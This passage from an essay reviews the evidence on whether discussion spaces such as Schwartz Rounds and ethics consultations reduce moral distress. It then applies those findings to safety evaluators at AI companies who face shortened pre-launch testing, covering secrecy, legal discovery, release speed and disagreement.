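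Suppose 80 people go to a first session, 20 of them distressed, and the sessions have no effect. Over the following months, 10 of the 20 recover and 10 others become distressed, so the total stays at 20. But people who are having a bad time at work find it hard to get away at lunchtime. Of the 20 who are distressed at the end, only 4 attended regularly, and 2 of those were also distressed at the start. Of the 60 who are well at the end, 36 attended regularly, and 6 of those were distressed at the start. A researcher who looks only at the 40 regular attenders will find that 8 were distressed at the start and 4 at the end, so distress will seem to have halved even though the sessions had no effect.

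Dawson and colleagues report that most of the people they excluded for poor attendance had missed Rounds because large organisations rotated them between sites. If so, the real bias is probably smaller than in this example. Some staff may also have started attending because of an upsetting case that would have troubled them less over time anyway. The survey is encouraging, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the Rounds.

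### What randomised trials have found

Randomisation avoids self-selection because chance decides who takes part, but few researchers have used it to study moral distress. *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals* (Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues, 2026) found 32 studies of attempts to reduce moral distress, only four of them randomised. Twenty-one of the 32 measured moral distress directly and had usable results.

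| Study design | Studies with usable results | Studies reporting a clear fall in moral distress |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 4 | 2 |
| Comparison group without randomisation | 5 | 1 |
| No comparison group | 12 | 5 |

Of the other 13 studies, eight found no significant change, four had mixed results and one found an increase. The two successful randomised trials both tested educational programmes for nurses in Iran, so they are poor evidence about whether discussion helps.

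The review includes one randomised trial of group discussion, *Effects of ethics communication in health care* (Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund, 2025). It randomised nine wards at a Swedish university hospital, some of which held organised group discussions about ethically difficult situations. Lang-Illievich and colleagues list the trial among those that found no change in moral distress. This disappointing result comes from the most direct test available, though nine wards are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

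*Evaluation of Interventions to Address Moral Distress* (Wocial, Miller and colleagues, 2023) tested a two-phase programme of ethics discussions with a crossover design, in which each group switches between conditions and serves as its own comparison. The review reports no change there either.

Results are somewhat better in studies without a comparison group. In *Addressing neonatal intensive care unit clinicians’ distress via interprofessional meetings*, clinicians reported less moral distress after meetings about difficult cases and agreed less strongly that the care had been bad or the team divided. They were just as sad about the cases as before. But distress often fades after a crisis, so a meeting held at the worst moment may seem to help even if it does nothing. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a small study that found no improvement.

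The evidence on moral distress consultation has the same weakness, since no randomised trial has tested the services in Lang-Illievich and colleagues' review. Amos, Whitehead and Epstein (2024), in *Moral Distress Consultation Services*, argue that moral distress often reflects inadequate staffing or poor teamwork, so the organisation has to deal with the causes. That is a good reason for consultants to talk to managers as well as to distressed staff.

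Some survey evidence suggests that ordinary ethics consultations, which usually concern one patient's treatment, reduce moral distress. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review, cites a survey in which 28 of 35 respondents said that involving the ethics service had reduced their moral distress at least somewhat. Respondents judged the effect themselves afterwards, and there was no comparison group.

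Lang-Illievich and colleagues' review includes only one study of moral case deliberation under that name, a qualitative study of two Dutch nursing homes. Such a study can show how staff experience the discussions but can't measure their effect on distress. Lang-Illievich and colleagues report that earlier reviews also concluded that no single intervention has clearly worked.

### Speaking up, decisions and departures

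An organisation might want discussion spaces even if they did not reduce distress, because they could reveal problems, as the electricians' meetings did. After the meetings in the neonatal unit, clinicians agreed less strongly that their voice had not been heard. That is promising, but people who feel heard in a meeting about a case may still not challenge a decision the next day.

*From reporting to improving* (2024) looked at two kinds of case review in a French hospital. Staff who took part had a more favourable view of how the hospital responded to errors and learnt from them, but staffing problems and weak support from leaders limited the gains.

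*Bridging the gap between culture and safety in a critical care context* (Leuridan, 2020) applies the idea of work debate spaces to a French critical care unit. Leuridan observed the unit as an ethnographer and argues that appealing to people's attitudes does little for safety without suitable structures. The unit had formal and informal spaces that depended on each other, such as morbidity and mortality meetings, where staff review deaths and complications, and the handover between shifts. An ethnography of one unit can show how discussion affects practice there, but not how much less safe the unit would be without it.

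Informal spaces are easy to overlook in an office. When an evaluator hands unfinished tests to a colleague, she can mention that a tool kept crashing, and he may know why. If the company replaces that conversation with a form, it could lose information that a weekly meeting would not recover.

The research contains far fewer examples of changed decisions. Only one of Lang-Illievich and colleagues' 32 studies tested an intervention aimed mainly at removing a cause of moral distress. In that study, a hospital changed its policy to let nurses call in palliative care specialists directly. This gave nurses more authority, which should reduce moral distress as Jameton defines it, but the study isn't among those that found a clear fall in distress. One policy at one hospital can't settle whether more authority helps, though the result is a reason not to take it for granted.

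Other changes are less direct. *Clinical ethics consultations* cites a survey in which consultations made the people who requested them more confident in their final treatment plans 41 times and less confident three times, though a doctor can become more confident in a plan without changing it. The review *Can Schwartz Center Rounds support healthcare staff with emotional challenges at work* describes a British study by Farr and Barker in which Rounds prompted organisations to introduce other forms of staff support. The review rates the study's interviews as moderate evidence and its figures as low-quality.

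The evidence is weakest on turnover, because none of these studies seems to have counted departures. *Reducing moral distress through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a study of a weekly conference of newborn intensive care and palliative care staff, used a questionnaire with two questions about intention to leave. Even a fall in departures would be ambiguous, because an honest discussion might convince the evaluator that she ought to leave.

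### Talk in place of change

A company could hold weekly meetings, thank employees for their honesty and change nothing. *Quand l'essentiel n'est pas dit* ("When the essential goes unsaid"; Francoise and Abord de Chatillon, 2021) describes a French engineering site where something like this happened. The site, called AE+ in the paper, builds advanced equipment for space and nuclear projects. It had grown from 500 to 1,000 employees in six years, and about twenty people had suffered burnout in the previous two years.

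AE+ held many well-organised meetings, and the researchers observed 23 of them with employees they had trained. Engineers examined technical problems in great detail, but when someone said a project was understaffed, the others fell silent, moved to the next item or told him to do his best. They were proud of doing what other companies couldn't, so admitting a limit felt like failure. Teams rewrote schedules and altered figures to hide the strain, and a project manager's leave for burnout was officially attributed to an allergy.

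People who sounded sure of themselves in meetings sometimes wept in private interviews. When the researchers presented their findings, the site's director said he didn't understand the talk of things going unsaid. Another director then confirmed one of their examples, that staff had bought screws at a DIY shop because the supply department couldn't keep up. An employee admitted that he had arranged to be away on the day of an important test because the equipment contained so many improvised fixes.

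The managers eventually agreed to slow the company's growth, a recommendation they had long thought unacceptable. They cut the targets for 2019 and doubled the human resources staff within about a year. But Francoise and Abord de Chatillon were judging their own intervention, and they don't report whether burnout fell. They also explain the silence with a psychoanalytic theory that is hard to test, in which the company is a mother whom the engineers fear disappointing. Their observations of the meetings are useful even without that theory.

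In some ways, AE+ was more like a frontier AI company than a hospital is. It had talented engineers, rapid growth and a strong belief in its own importance. An AI team could likewise spend an hour discussing the statistics of a test and never mention that the team has too few people to run the test properly.

Discussing problems without the authority to fix them might also make people more distressed, as the city employees' experience with ethics workshops suggests. If an evaluator explains before five launches in a row what she had no time to test, and nobody answers, she may end up angrier than if she had tried not to think about it.

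Defenders of work debate spaces reply that a meeting with no route to decisions doesn't count as one, because the route is part of the design. This is a fair answer to someone who cites AE+ as it was before the researchers arrived, but it becomes circular if defenders can use it to disqualify every failure. A company could avoid this by deciding in advance who has to answer a team's questions and how quickly, then counting the reasoned answers and the changes that follow. If the answers came on time and people were still as distressed and silent as before, the design would have failed.

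A route is not always enough, either. Managers at AE+ attended many of the meetings and had the power to hire people, but nobody would discuss the shortage. The results for Schwartz Rounds, if they are real, suggest that talking can relieve some kinds of distress even without a route. A route probably matters most when somebody else could remove the constraint causing the distress, as in the evaluator's case.

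### What technology workers have now

The University of Sydney offers a free tool called the "Lake of Ethical Reflection" for designers, developers and other technology workers. It uses pictures and the metaphor of a lake to help people tell stories about "ethical tensions", the conflicts between their own intentions and the aims of their profession or employer. They can use it alone or in a group to examine their values, how they respond to conflict and whom they turn to for support.

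The researchers developed the tool in a project with technology workers, educators and other researchers. They found that ethical tensions are distressing and that some people respond by investigating the problem, some by suppressing it and others by trying to start a conversation. Some looked for support in the communities around them, and the researchers think employers should help such communities grow. There seems to be no published test of whether the tool reduces distress or changes decisions. It could help the evaluator explain to colleagues why the five days bother her, but her employer would have to add the route to the executives.

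The closest documented practices at frontier AI companies are perhaps Anthropic's forum for sharing concerns and the internal Google channel where Alex Turner first posted his worries. People can find allies there, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone has to respond to their posts. Some teams may already hold regular discussions much like the evaluator's without having written about them. The rest of this section is therefore inference, based on hospitals, industrial companies and what is known about AI companies.

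### Secrecy between teams

An electrician can show anyone in his company a photograph of a dangerous panel. The evaluator's employer has good reason to restrict her records, even inside the company, where most of her colleagues may not know the model exists. But the restrictions can stop her from learning that three other teams have had to shorten their tests too.

In a workable arrangement, an evaluator could tell executives and other teams what testing is missing without revealing anything dangerous, for example by saying, "We ran two of the six planned tasks, once each." The evaluator could discuss the details within their own team, whose members have the same access. One person with access to several teams' work could then compare the teams' questions and notice that they share a problem.

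Hospitals have a similar difficulty with patient confidentiality. Speakers at a Schwartz Round prepare their stories with the organisers, which gives them a chance to remove identifying details. A security specialist could check an evaluator's summary for secrets in the same way, as long as the specialist didn't soften its criticism.

### Managers in the room

Before the neonatal meetings, nurses' moral distress averaged 6.1 and physicians' 3.8. The people with more authority over treatment were less distressed, so a manager can't infer from his own calm that his team is fine. At an AI company, he may also influence his staff's bonuses and promotions, and he may have agreed to the launch date.

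Maben and colleagues found that Rounds worked partly because some people showed vulnerability, which encouraged others to do the same. A manager could start by describing a test he once cut and now wishes he had run. That is easier to admit in a Round, where nobody has to decide anything, than in a meeting about next week's launch.

The team could meet alone for half an hour, agree on its questions, and then invite him in to hear them. He would give his own opinion last. The company would have to keep what people said out of their performance reviews, and somebody else would have to pass on questions about his own decisions. Outside researchers did this at AE+, but their project took 85 working days over eighteen months, so a company could hardly repeat it for every team.

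Junior staff might still stay away, as many did from the Rounds. An hour during working hours would suit them better than a voluntary lunch, because they wouldn't have to ask permission to leave their desks.

### Notes that could end up in court

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. If a model harmed someone, a note recording that two of six evaluators thought the tests were too short could become evidence against the company, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. Having a lawyer attend the discussion wouldn't solve this, because legal privilege generally protects requests for legal advice, not ordinary engineering discussions. American law shields some hospital safety reviews from discovery, but AI companies have no obvious equivalent.

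Without a note, the team can't easily put its question to the executives or check a month later what they promised. A note could hurt the company, but a record of a serious question and a careful answer could also help it show that it took the danger seriously.

The lawyers and the team could agree in advance on a short standard record of the question, the facts behind it, the answer and who gave it. The record needn't say which evaluator held which opinion. The company would keep these records for a fixed time but would have to stop deleting them once it expected a lawsuit, because destroying evidence could harm it far more than an embarrassing record. The details differ between countries, but staff everywhere need to know before they speak that the company can't promise complete confidentiality.

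### Release speed

A monthly discussion is too infrequent for the evaluator. If sessions take place every four weeks and her tests last one working week, three out of four launches will have no session during testing. A weekly meeting would always fall within the testing period and would take one hour of a forty-hour week, or 2.5 per cent of the team's time. Even that hour may be hard to keep free. Ward staff struggled to get to Schwartz Rounds, and the teams that most need to discuss their lack of time will have the least time to attend.

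Much of the work could happen between launches. In a quiet month, the team and the executives could agree on the shortest acceptable set of tests and who may approve an exception. In the week of a launch, the evaluator would then ask for an exception or object to one, without having to argue from the beginning. She would also need a way to call an extra meeting at a day's notice.

The arrangement also needs a rule for questions still unanswered by the release date. The company could delay the launch until they are answered, which few executives would accept, or it could record in the release decision that executives went ahead without answering. Recording this takes almost no effort, and it would give executives a reason to reply, because few people want their names beside an unanswered safety question.

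### Disagreement about fundamentals

The electricians disagreed about how dangerous a loose panel was, but they all wanted customers to have electricity. Evaluators may not share even a basic goal. One may think her company makes the world safer by staying ahead of careless rivals, while another thinks no company should be building such models. Further discussion of a test schedule won't resolve that disagreement. Arguing about the company's existence at every meeting won't improve the tests, but if nobody may raise the subject, it becomes the team's equivalent of AE+'s staff shortage.

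The team could keep its weekly meeting for the work and discuss the larger question separately, a few times a year, without having to reach a decision. Before testing starts, each member could also write down which results would make them oppose the release. Two people with opposite views of the industry might name the same result, and could then work together to find out whether the model produces it. If one of them would oppose the release whatever the tests found, it would be better for both to know that before they start.

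A colleague like that needs something a meeting can't provide, such as a transfer to other work that doesn't damage her career. Even a transfer would not have satisfied Jacob Coxon, because he objected to the race between companies.
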